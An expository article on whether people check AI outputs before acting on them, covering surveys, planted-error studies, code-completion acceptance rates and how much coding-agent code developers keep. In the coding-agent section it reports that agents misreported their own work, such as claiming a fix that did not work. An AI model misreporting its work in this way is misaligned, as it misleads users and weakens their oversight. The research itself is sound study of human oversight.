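# Whether people check AI outputs before acting on them

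## What counts as checking and how it can be measured

People ask AI systems for computer code, legal citations, answers to everyday questions and, increasingly, actions that the systems carry out themselves. Some outputs are wrong, and a wrong output often looks just like a right one. A language model can invent a court case or a scientific paper and describe it as fluently as a real one. Whether people review outputs before using them is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a review.

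The assumption that people check AI outputs matters in AI safety because a well-known proposal for making advanced AI less dangerous relies on it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Holden Karnofsky distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI. Both calculate which action would best serve some aim, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool only displays it along with the alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one "for me to consider, use and export or discard as I wish". Karnofsky thought a very capable system would be far safer as a tool, in part because a tool has no aim of its own that deceiving people could serve. But part of the protection depends on users considering the output before they act on it. If they follow whatever the tool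 recommends, its mistakes affect the world about as directly as an agent's.

### Asking, reading, checking and answering for the result

Karnofsky's driver asks for the route, reads it, decides whether it makes sense and suffers the delay if it does not. In an organisation, four people can split these tasks, with a junior employee typing the prompt, a colleague reading the draft, someone else comparing it with the sources and a manager signing it. Two people can also split them, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which one lawyer did his research with ChatGPT and another signed the filing.

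People can divide the work of checking. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), describes a hospital where a radiologist reviews the regions that an AI tool has marked on a brain scan, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer watches for decline in the tool's performance over time. Somebody must assign these duties, they argue, because oversight "does not arise incidentally". Otherwise, the person who asked for the output may expect the person who signs off on it to check it, while the signer assumes that the requester already has. Gaube and colleagues also warn of arrangements that make people responsible for harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

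A person can also accept responsibility for checking and still not do it. In a survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 89.5% of respondents said that verifying a chatbot's answers was fully or mostly their own responsibility, but only 29.9% said they checked regularly, and 35.5% checked rarely or never. The exact shares deserve little weight because the survey comes from a vendor. Still, respondents were describing their own behavior, and most had no obvious reason to make themselves look careless.

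### What a check is

To check an output is to compare it with something that could show it to be wrong: a source, a test, the requirements of the task, or one's own knowledge. Much behaviour that looks careful does not meet this definition. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers think aloud while using chatbots for half an hour each on tasks from their own work. One checked a chatbot's claim that a paper used the phrase "mind perception theory" by searching the paper for it, found nothing, dropped the word "theory" and located the passage. Another distrusted the chatbot's arithmetic and checked it by recalculating an example in a programming environment. A third watched a list of neatly formatted references appear and said "I like the look of that". This was not a check, because neat formatting doesn't show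 that a reference is real, and the same study found fabricated references in proper academic style.

Skimming is a similarly weak check. Chatbots often opened by paraphrasing the question, and several researchers took this as a sign that the rest of the answer would address it. Sometimes it did not, and only people who read on and compared the answer with the question noticed.

A model's agreement with its own earlier answer is weak evidence that the answer is right, because both responses come from the same training, with the same gaps. Asking the model for its sources may not help either. One researcher asked three times and received invented references along with the same two partly relevant links. Among the students interviewed for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), some followed links to see whether a paper existed or redid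 calculations by hand, while one treated agreement between different AI responses as a form of checking.

Whether consulting a different AI system counts as checking is harder to decide, but there is some evidence that it helps. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of them deliberately wrong, and let them look anything up. People who consulted more AI sources got more questions right overall, while opening ordinary websites showed no such association. But the association with AI sources was clear only on questions the chatbot had answered correctly. On the questions it had answered wrongly, neither AI sources nor websites were associated with detectably better accuracy. Consulting a second AI seems to have reassured people about correct answers more than it helped them notice wrong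 ones.

Even a real check covers only some faults. Following a link, for example, shows that a paper exists, but not whether it supports the claim. A check also protects fully only if it happens before the output has had its effect. Visani Scozzi and colleagues found that six of the researchers they observed put off verification until they needed the information for a paper or thesis. Waiting is sensible if the check then happens, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues call that later point "a moment which may never come".

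The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which human oversight is "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, rather than being a symbolic presence. This is a good test of a whole oversight arrangement, but it is too strict as a definition of a single check. Someone who compares a correct citation with the original has checked it, even though the outcome stays the same. It is therefore necessary to measure both how often people check and how often their checks catch anything, but most evidence covers only one of these.

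### Kinds of evidence and what they leave out

The simplest way to learn whether people check is to ask them. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 Americans, many of whom said that they check, for instance by comparing the output with other material online. Surveys can capture people's motives, as well as checks that leave no trace on a computer, such as a phone call to a colleague. But they are a poor measure of behavior. A meta-analysis by Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) compared people's reports of how much they used phones, social media and similar technology with logs of their actual use, and found a correlation of 0.38. The average self-report came within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons. The rest were split evenly between overstatement and understatement,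 so no standard adjustment would correct the self-reports.

People have more reason to overstate how much they check than how much time they spend on a phone, because they feel they ought to check. Research on web use before chatbots points that way. People generally told Miriam Metzger and Andrew Flanagin that they verified online information, but observing them suggested otherwise, according to a summary from UC Santa Barbara.

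Usage logs record what people do, rather than what they remember doing. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI Systems*, had 12 undergraduates judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They counted hovering over a reference as light inspection and clicking on it as deeper verification. Both rates stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The sample is very small, and the measure can err in either direction. A student who already knows why leaves change colour in autumn can judge the answer without using the references, and another may click on a reference without reading it. Ouyang and Narechania caution that cursor movement is an incomplete proxy for attention.

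Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension because they considered earlier self-reports of outside searching too noisy. The extension recorded which pages people opened but not what they did there. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened a non-AI source for all six questions and 63 for none, so an average checking rate would describe few of them. Participants may also have checked more than they would in ordinary life, since they had knowingly installed the tracker and every question page had a "Web Search" button. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed people directly as they talked through their work on a shared screen, but still could not see most of the quick decisions not to verify.

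Recorded failures, such as court orders, incident reports and bug databases, establish that an error with real stakes got past everyone, and an inquiry sometimes establishes who looked at what. But a failure is recorded only if somebody notices it, and nobody keeps a matching record of the errors people caught or the outputs that were fine, so these cases can't give a rate. Company data can have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post about its coding agent, includes an analysis of harmful actions in real sessions. The company used only sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, so the figures leave out any harm the pipeline missed.

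Researchers can get a rate by planting errors in AI outputs and counting how many get past the participants, as Yazan and colleagues did in their experiment. In *Do Employees Double-Check AI?*, Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana (2026) propose a similar experiment, in which a literature review task includes fabricated citations and misleading conclusions, and system logs record whether people verify them. They suggest that scepticism leads to checking only when people have the ability and the time. Logging the checks alongside the planted errors would help show which of these is missing.

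Experiments that measure how often people catch AI errors are artificial. Participants know they are being studied, and their own lawsuit or codebase is not at risk. The mix of errors is also artificial. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and for each wrong answer the researchers chose the most common misleading result from web searches, which is harder to spot than a random mistake. Applying a catch rate from one such study to another setting therefore requires some argument. Regulators face a version of this difficulty. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum contrast simple checklists, which may be ineffective, with empirical tests, which take a lot of resources.

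### Counting the errors that get through

A short formula connects these measurements. Let N be the number of outputs that a person acts on, counted before any check has removed some, and p the share of them that are faulty. The checking rate r is the share of outputs that the person checks first. The detection rate d is the chance that a check finds an error that is there. If checks fall on good and faulty outputs alike, a faulty output meets a check with probability r, and the check exposes the fault with probability d. The catch rate is then r × d, and the number of uncaught errors is

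U = N × p × (1 − r × d)

If 5% of 200 outputs are faulty, there are 10 errors. A person who checks half of the outputs and finds 60% of the errors in those has a catch rate of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so they catch three errors and miss seven. If they checked every output, still finding 60% of the errors, they would miss four. Reducing that number further would require better checks.

Skill at checking AI outputs does not improve automatically with practice. The students in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* strongly endorsed verification but reported less growth in their ability to evaluate accuracy.

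A planted-error study normally measures only the product r × d. When Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command to review, it recorded whether each tester approved it, so a tester who never read the command counted the same as one who read it and saw no danger. A catch rate of 30% could mean that people check 30% of outputs and catch every error in those, or that they check every output but catch only 30% of the errors. Reminders to check would suit the first case, and better tools or training would suit the second.

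The formula also needs changing if suspicion makes people more likely to check faulty outputs. The checking rate among faulty outputs then replaces r. Suppose the person in the example checks only 40 of the 200 outputs. If they choose at random, those 40 would include two of the 10 errors, and with d at 0.6 about nine errors would go through. If suspicion leads them to check eight of the 10 errors, only about five go through, fewer than when they checked half of all the outputs at random. If faulty outputs look especially convincing, people may check them less often than other outputs, and more errors can go through than with random checking.

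The researchers whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed often checked a claim when it clashed with what they knew of a paper or a field, which suggests that suspicion sometimes leads people to check claims that are wrong. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues it apparently did not, since whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference to whether people opened another source. Those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to open ordinary websites, but they gave that rating after answering, so a confusing search may have caused the doubt. The most likely reason for the difference between the studies is that the researchers were working near their own subjects, whereas few people have a prior opinion on which country has the most forest per head. For people outside their expertise, the version of the formula with random checks is probably the better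 approximation.

### Why a high approval rate proves little by itself

Coding agents can ask the user for permission before each action, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. The company acknowledges that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands, but it sees the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may well be right, but the approval rate alone is not enough to establish it.

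Two reviewers can both approve 97% of requests but catch very different numbers of bad ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad. A careful reviewer rejects exactly those 30. Another reviewer rejects 30 at random without reading any. Because 3% of all requests are bad, the second reviewer catches about one bad request on average (0.9) and approves about 29.

Signal detection theory, a standard account of how observers tell a signal from noise, can describe the difference between the two reviewers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for errors in AI outputs, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses it to model how people take advice from an AI. The theory distinguishes discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad, from response bias, the general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever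 its quality. The two reviewers differ completely in discrimination but reject equally often, so their approval rates don't show the difference. In the model in *Beyond AI advice*, a readiness to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that accuracy and agreement with the AI, two other common measures, can conceal a shift in how much evidence people require before they accept an output.

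If the number of bad requests is known, an approval rate shows the minimum number that got through. A reviewer who rejects 30 of 1,000 requests can have stopped at most 30 bad ones, so if 100 were bad, at least 70 went through. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of proposed plans, and interprets the difference as closer scrutiny of plans. Checking that interpretation would require knowing how many of the plans were bad, and users can also reject a sound plan because they want the work done another way.

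## Code completion and what an accepted suggestion shows

Code completion was the first AI programming aid to come into wide use, and programmers accept or reject almost every output. GitHub, which hosts software projects, launched its Copilot tool in June 2022 (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026). When a programmer pauses while typing in the editor, Copilot sends part of the code written so far to a language model and shows the model's continuation in grey after the cursor. Pressing Tab puts the grey text into the file, and pressing Escape or typing something different dismisses it.

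An editor may request a code suggestion when the programmer hasn't asked for one. Programmers can ask deliberately, for instance by writing a comment that describes the code they want and waiting for it to appear, but stopping to think about the next line sends the same signal. In CodeCompose, the internal tool described in *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024), the editor sends a new request after a pause of only 20 milliseconds. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that at JetBrains, which makes programming editors, only 31% of requests led to a suggestion on the screen.

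Pressing Tab also comes before acting on the output. The accepted text stays in the programmer's own copy of the file and affects nobody else until the programmer commits it to the shared project. The programmer can still check it before then, which is one reason the keypress is hard to interpret.

### From display to surviving code

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), a study by GitHub's own researchers, tracked what happened to Copilot's suggestions, including after users accepted them. It used four weeks of logs from early 2022, covering 2,047 people who had Copilot running during their everyday programming. The logs record an "opportunity" whenever the editor detects that a completion might fit, for example because the cursor is not in the middle of a word. They also record whether Copilot showed a completion and whether the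 user accepted it. The average user had 13,085 opportunities, saw 1,872 completions and accepted 504, or 27% of those shown.

Copilot then rechecked each accepted completion after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. It counted a completion as "unchanged" if the text was still there exactly as accepted, and as "mostly unchanged" if its edit distance from the original was below 33%. Edit distance is the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. Completions that counted only as "mostly unchanged" are those that users edited lightly, and completions that counted as neither are those they rewrote or deleted.

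| Time after acceptance | Unchanged | Lightly edited | Heavily edited or deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| 120 seconds | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| 300 seconds | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 600 seconds | 46% | 30% | 24% |

More than a third of accepted completions changed within half a minute, so programmers were clearly still paying attention to many of them after accepting them. The 46% that stayed the same for ten minutes are harder to interpret, because they presumably include both correct code that the programmer had read and code that nobody had looked at. Edits are ambiguous too, since people rename variables in good code.

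Ziegler and colleagues wanted a usage figure that would predict how productive people felt, and were not studying checking. They expected persistence, meaning whether accepted completions stay in the code, to do well, because a completion that someone accepts and then has to delete wastes time twice. Acceptance rate did better, with a correlation of 0.24 with a productivity score built from 12 survey questions. The share of accepted completions still unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of zero. They explain that a suggestion can be valuable as a template to tinker with. If so, people often press Tab because they think a suggestion is a useful start, which is a much weaker judgement than thinking it is right.

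In the same logs, users in the United States accepted 21.2% of completions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The difference probably reflects who programs at weekends rather than a lapse in vigilance. When Ziegler and colleagues modelled it, the time itself had very little effect. People who do most of their programming at weekends accept more suggestions in general, perhaps because personal projects are easier to make suggestions for, and people who programmed outside their usual hours accepted a slightly smaller share than they normally did.

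### Acceptance rates count different things

At Meta, 16,000 developers accepted 22% of the 4.5 million suggestions that CodeCompose showed them. Murali and colleagues counted only suggestions that stayed on the screen for at least 750 milliseconds, so that developers had a chance to see and understand them. This rule probably raises the acceptance rate, because it excludes suggestions that appeared briefly while somebody was typing, and people presumably ignored most of those. Meeting the 750-millisecond threshold is weak evidence that a developer read a suggestion. In that time, a developer can notice a line of code and perhaps recognise it, but can hardly compare it with what the program needs, and a suggestion can stay on the screen for a minute while the developer looks at something else.

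Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024) use a stricter definition of acceptance in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*. Ansible Lightspeed is a Red Hat and IBM tool for writing Ansible, a language that automates the running of computer systems. The study analysed 62,099 suggestions to 3,910 people who had used the tool on more than one day. They accepted 40,938 (65.9%). Sahoo and colleagues then compared each accepted suggestion with what was later in the file. Users had deleted 7,436 and, in another 2,713, rewritten at least half of the suggestion. In 306 more, they had made smaller edits but replaced the module, the component that determines what the task does. Excluding all of these gives what Sahoo and colleagues call the strong acceptance rate, 49.1%.

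About a quarter of the accepted suggestions did not stay in the code. It is uncertain why people accept code and then delete it, but Sahoo and colleagues suggest that suggestions are hard to review as grey text, so users accept them to read them properly. Users may also have been trying out different task descriptions and discarding the results.

Strong acceptance is a better measure of whether a suggestion was useful, but not of whether the user checked it. It excludes a suggestion that a user reads closely, finds half wrong and repairs, but includes one that a user accepts without reading and leaves unchanged. It also excludes some suggestions that users edited for reasons other than errors. Of 1,710 accepted suggestions in which users changed the module, 346 involved only shortening a correct name to a form the user preferred.

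The differences between these rates could come from how each tool is used and whose use was counted, so Ansible users' higher rate doesn't show that they are more trusting or that their tool is better. A Lightspeed user types the name of a task, presses Enter and gets about six lines of code for it, while a CodeCompose user gets a single line, perhaps after only pausing to think. People are likely to accept more of what they have just requested by name. Lightspeed's figure also leaves out everyone who tried the tool for a single day, and Copilot's comes from people who answered a survey during a free preview and who accepted slightly more than other users.

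Rates calculated among accepted suggestions within each tool are a little safer to compare. In Copilot, 24% of accepted completions had been removed or heavily changed after ten minutes; in Lightspeed, 26% of accepted suggestions failed the stricter test. The cut-offs differ (a third of the text for Copilot, half for Lightspeed), so the similarity is partly luck. Still, a sizeable minority of acceptances were provisional in both tools, despite their very different acceptance rates.

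More recent figures show the same spread. JetBrains reports that users accept about 31% of the suggestions they see. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a rate of around one third for Copilot at the software company ZoomInfo. *Smart Paste* (2025) gives an acceptance rate of 45% for a Google feature that adjusts code after a developer pastes it somewhere new. After 30 minutes, 58% of the characters that the feature added were still in the file, compared with 54% for Google's ordinary code completion. Those are shares of characters, so long suggestions weigh more than short ones, and they can't be compared with Copilot's shares of whole completions.

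| Tool | What sets off a suggestion | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, 2022 | A suitable point in the typing | All completions shown to survey respondents | 27% |
| CodeCompose, 2023 | A very short pause | Suggestions displayed for at least 750 milliseconds | 22% |
| Ansible Lightspeed, 2023–24 | A task name, then Enter | Suggestions to returning users | 65.9% |
| Ansible Lightspeed, strong acceptance | The same | As above, without deleted or heavily edited suggestions | 49.1% |
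| Smart Paste, 2025 | Pasting code | All suggestions | 45% |
| JetBrains, 2026 | Typing, with automatic filters | Completions shown, accepted with Tab | 31% |

A toolmaker can also change the acceptance rate without any change in how users behave. De Moor and colleagues built a filter that uses signals such as typing speed to predict which suggestions a user will turn down, and hides them. In trials comparing users with and without the filter, acceptance rates were higher with it by 47% for Java, 33% for Python and 48% for Kotlin (relative increases, so a rate of 30% would become 40% to 44%). The share of code that came from completion seemed to fall by 10% to 14%, but the trials had only 62 to 151 users in each group, too few to rule out chance. The trials give no evidence that users checked suggestions more or less carefully. Ziegler and colleagues point out that if a tool cut each suggestion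 in half and offered the halves one after the other, it would probably get two acceptances instead of one.

### Checking before and after the keypress

Researchers have to ask programmers what they do between seeing a suggestion and responding to it. For *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 people from a large organisation spend up to 20 minutes each on a programming task with that year's version of Copilot. Straight afterwards, each participant watched a recording of their screen, which software had split into segments wherever a suggestion appeared or the participant responded to one. Participants labelled each segment with one of 12 activities. These included verifying a suggestion, writing new code and "deferring thought", which meant accepting a suggestion without completely verifying it but planning to do so afterwards.

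Participants accepted 34.0% of the 1,024 suggestions Copilot showed them, with individual rates from 14% to 61%. The activity labelled "actively thinking about and verifying" a suggestion took up 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, including writing new code (14%). All but one participant spent at least a tenth of their time on it. This is substantial evidence that programmers don't simply accept suggestions automatically, though the label could include time spent thinking about code without checking it.

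Participants marked 61 segments as deferred thought. Sometimes they wanted to see the code in the editor's colours, which make its structure easier to follow than grey text does. At other times the code could not be verified yet. In one example, Copilot wrote a statistical model line by line, and an early line called a function named "cost" that Copilot did not propose until several suggestions later. Length does not seem to explain deferral. Deferred suggestions averaged 76 characters and those verified first averaged 69, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

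After participants deferred thinking about a suggestion, the probability that their next activity was verifying was 0.54. If they had moved between the 12 activities at random, it would have been about 0.08, so they did intend to come back. In the other cases, they did something else first and may have returned later or not at all, so the share of deferred checks that never happened could be anywhere from zero to nearly half.

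The probability that participants later edited an accepted suggestion was 0.18 when they had verified it first and 0.53 when they had deferred the check. The 0.53 is better read as a sign of how much unscreened code needs fixing, and so of what would have stayed in the file if participants had not gone back, than as evidence that deferring leads to worse code. The two groups of suggestions differ from the start, because people who verify first reject many bad suggestions, while deferred suggestions are accepted unscreened and may have been deferred precisely because they looked unfinished. The 0.53 is based on about 60 cases, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, and probably more because the same few people contributed several cases each.

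Measuring only the time before acceptance would have missed most of the time spent verifying deferred suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues found that the average verification time for these suggestions rose from 3.3 seconds to 15.2 when they included verification after acceptance (the median rose from 2.0 to 6.5). When participants had verified a suggestion before accepting it, they verified it again afterwards 19% of the time.

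It is uncertain how far these numbers apply beyond the 21 participants. Eleven of them had never used Copilot before, and newcomers may inspect an unfamiliar tool more closely than people who have used it for a year. Nineteen worked in Python. The researchers set the tasks, sessions lasted 12 minutes on average, and nobody was going to run the code in a real product, so participants had less reason to check than they would at work. However, they knew they would have to watch and describe their own behaviour, which may have made them check more. The technology has also changed a great deal since then. Codex, the kind of model behind Copilot at the time, solved 37.7% of the problems in a standard programming test on its first attempt. Users of such a tool often met errors, which gave them reason to check its suggestions.

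The difference between checking a suggestion before accepting it and checking it afterwards should still matter when the numbers change, because it follows from how the tools work. The log shows the same single acceptance whether a programmer presses Tab after half a second and never looks back, or presses Tab to read the code in colour, then runs it and corrects two lines. Treating every acceptance as checked therefore overestimates how often programmers check, while treating quick acceptances as unchecked underestimates it by missing the checks that come later. Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting the accepted suggestions that survive for some period, such as ten minutes. This removes many provisional acceptances but doesn't distinguish unread code from code that someone has approved.

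### What a rejection shows

Rejections also prove little, because a programmer who rejects a suggestion usually hasn't found anything wrong with it. In the sessions that Mozannar and colleagues recorded, participants accepted 80% of the suggestions they were verifying while these were on the screen. They accepted only 7% of those that appeared while they were writing new code, and 11% of those that appeared while they were writing a comment to steer Copilot. The log records the rest as rejections, although in many cases the programmer just kept typing.

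By a rough calculation, at most about 13% of rejections came while the programmer was verifying a suggestion. Participants accepted 34 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 66. If all 34 acceptances came from verifying, at an acceptance rate of 80%, participants would have verified 42 or 43 suggestions and rejected eight or nine of those. Mozannar and colleagues also give 70% for the acceptance rate during verifying, which would raise the limit to 22%. Some quick looks were not labelled as verifying, because a participant who glanced at a suggestion and then typed something else had to label the segment as typing, but such a glance is a weak check at best.

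De Moor and colleagues make a related distinction in JetBrains's own figures. They track explicit cancellations, in which the user presses Escape, clicks elsewhere or moves the cursor, separately from suggestions that the user ignores by typing on. They consider a cancellation more likely to be a sign of annoyance, though it still doesn't show whether the code was bad or merely in the way.

An acceptance rate can depend heavily on what counts as a rejection. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built a completion tool called Clover and tested it on 55 students in a programming course at Temple University. Clover counts a suggestion as rejected if the student presses Tab and then immediately edits the text. By this definition, students on average accepted 18.4 suggestions, edited 17.7 right after pressing Tab, deleted 0.6 and ignored 36.3, for an acceptance rate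 of about 25%. Counting every press of Tab as an acceptance, as most toolmakers do, would put the rate near 48%. A count of Tab presses also misses suggestions that students typed out character by character, which 34 of the 55 did at least once.

### Frequent acceptance and planted errors

Clover was built to test whether students were paying attention. Its suggestions came from Google's Gemini 3, a far stronger model than the Codex of 2022. It occasionally suggested a line that did not fit what the student was doing, such as one that counted down where the program needed to count up, and recorded whether the student accepted it. The students did not know about these planted errors. Those who accepted a larger share of suggestions with Tab also tended to accept more of the planted ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match between the two rankings.

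Hutchison and colleagues treat frequent Tab presses as a possible sign of reduced engagement, which is plausible, but part of the correlation between Tab presses and accepted planted errors is arithmetic. A student who accepts 80% of all suggestions without reading any will accept about 80% of the planted errors, while one who accepts 10% at random will accept about 10% of them and so pass most of the attention checks without having paid any more attention. Approval rates for agents have the same weakness. A gap between each student's acceptance rates for planted and ordinary suggestions would show attention.

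Accepting a planted error also doesn't mean that the student never found it. Hutchison and colleagues call the planted lines "inconsistent" rather than incorrect because a student can still correct them later and end up with a working program. Students who spent less time on each suggestion ran their code more often (a correlation of −0.47), and some of them may have been accepting suggestions quickly and relying on tests to find errors. Failing the attention checks was only weakly associated with passing fewer tests at the end (−0.17). The final scores are weak evidence either way, because 22 of the 55 students passed all 26 tests and others submitted code that did not run at all.

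The time a suggestion stayed on screen was a poor measure of how carefully the student checked it. Suggestions stayed up for an average of 12.2 seconds before the student did anything. Longer times went with somewhat fewer failed attention checks (−0.26), but also with slightly worse results on the task (−0.17). A long pause can mean that someone is reading closely or is stuck, and an experienced programmer may need only a moment to see that a line is wrong.

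### How far agents have replaced completion

For many programmers, accepting suggestions one at a time is no longer the main way of working with AI. Demirer and colleagues divide the tools into three generations. The first is autocomplete. The second, which spread from early 2025, is agents that edit several files and run code while the developer watches. The third is agents that work on a whole task alone and then submit a pull request, which is a set of changes for someone to review before they enter the project. GitHub began offering one of these in May 2025.

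More people now use agents than Tab completion in Cursor, an AI code editor once known mainly for its completion, according to Latent Space's early 2026 podcast episode *Cursor's Third Era*. Cursor (2026) reports that 86.6% of its most engaged users had started a conversation with one agent while another was still running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the top tenth. Cursor's customers chose a product built around AI, so programmers elsewhere have probably moved to agents more slowly.

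Developers still use code completion. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, who typically kept autocomplete when they added agents, and one of the recent JetBrains trials involved some 3,500 users. But the balance of the code has shifted toward agents. Demirer and colleagues estimate that adopting autocomplete raised the number of lines a developer produced by 228%, while adopting agents that work alongside the developer raised it by 741%.

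Acceptance rates are now reported for coding agents too, and they are no easier to interpret. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, from the newsletter RDEL, summarises a study in which developers with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted agents' code 6% more often. Experienced developers may give agents better instructions and so get code worth accepting more often, or they may be quicker to trust it. Among the 21 programmers in the Copilot sessions, the more experienced ones accepted a smaller share of suggestions (30% against 38%), but the group was too small to establish a difference.

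The amount of code people accept at once has also changed. A completion is usually a line or a few lines, and it appears where the programmer is already looking. An agent's changes can span many files that the programmer did not have open, so somebody has to set aside time to read them.

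## Coding agents and whether developers read the code they keep

A programmer gives a coding agent a task, and the agent searches the project, edits files, runs commands and reports back. Unless the tool asks for approval of each edit, the changes are already in the programmer's files when the agent reports back. The programmer has to act only to remove them, whereas a completion has to be accepted to be kept. To read the changes, the programmer opens a diff, which shows every added and removed line, file by file.

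Diffs can be long. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of development at Bashi AI, a London start-up where agents had a part in about 84% of merged pull requests. A pull request that Manji picks as typical changed 922 lines, and a restyling of the user interface changed 1,325 lines in 56 files. A reviewer has to work out what each file did before. They also have to notice what is missing, because a diff doesn't list files the agent should have changed but didn't.

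The agent's own report is much shorter than the code, but it is a poor substitute for it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance whether it had succeeded. This figure leaves out every false report that nobody noticed or mentioned, so it is not an error rate for agents' reports.

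### How much agent code reaches a commit

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) measured how much agent-written code developers keep. Their dataset first came out in April 2026, and the September version holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. The developers chose to install Entire.io, a tool that saves each session's transcript and links it to the resulting commit. Baumann and colleagues replayed the agent's edits in order, marked each line as new or already there, and compared the result with what the developer committed.

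Of all the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding, the share was 65.0%. They describe these lines as surviving but call the measure "coding efficiency". Their "code survival rate" is slightly higher because it excludes lines that the agent itself replaced before the commit.

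Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, then replaces ten of them with ten new ones, and the developer commits 66 lines of the result. The agent has written 110 lines in total, so its coding efficiency is 66/110, or 60%. Its survival rate is 66/100, or 66%. The survival rate is the better measure of what developers do with the code in front of them, because it doesn't count the agent's own rewrites as rejections.

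| Who wrote the committed code | Coding efficiency | Code survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions with agent-written code | 59.4% | 65.4% |
| Developer and agent together | 55.9% | 62.6% |
| Agent, more than 99% (vibe coding) | 65.0% | 69.9% |

Other papers often give a figure of 44%. Tang and colleagues, for example, cite SWE-chat for the finding that only 44% of agent-written code survives into commits. That is the coding efficiency in the April release (44.3%), which is defined the same way as the 59.4% but based on older data. Between the two releases, the number of projects went from 205 to 707 and the share of sessions with Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%, so the rise in coding efficiency doesn't show that agents got better or that developers became less choosy.

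Developers deleted 29.8% of the lines that agents wrote and overwrote only about 3% by hand. Agents overwrote another 8.1%, typically after the user had objected to something. With code completion, developers often made light edits after accepting a suggestion, which gave at least a hint that somebody had read it. People who use agents mostly ask for corrections instead, so this evidence is largely missing.

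Deleting code shows that a developer made a selection, but not that they read the code. They might go through a diff and remove the third they find useless, or undo a whole afternoon's work with one command because a button is in the wrong place. The higher share in vibe coding is also ambiguous, and Baumann and colleagues say it could reflect either better-aimed output or less scrutiny.

The rates are probably too high as well. When a developer abandons everything an agent produced, the session usually leaves no log in the project, so the worst results are missing. The calculation also covers only the 47.7% of sessions that Baumann and colleagues could match cleanly to commits, and the developers are early adopters working on public code.

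Objections are better evidence that people check something. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, according to a language model's labels. The share was about the same in vibe coding. To object, a user must have compared something with what they wanted, but they need not have read any code. In one session, the agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that it still didn't work.

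Developers can't spot most security flaws by looking at a screenshot. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic scanner on projects before and after each commit. It found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 added lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in commits where the developer and agent both wrote code and 0.12 in commits the developer wrote alone. We would expect this difference if vibe coders test how a program behaves but seldom read its code, though they may also work on different kinds of programs.

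### Why survival after merging gives no clear verdict

Researchers can also measure survival after a project has merged the code. If developers had accepted bad code, someone might have to change it soon. Earlier studies disagree about whether this happens, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to how researchers measure survival. The study ran 88 versions of the same comparison between agent and human code, using 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects. The versions differed, for instance, in whether they counted lines or pull requests, what counted as a change, and whether they compared code within a project or across all projects.

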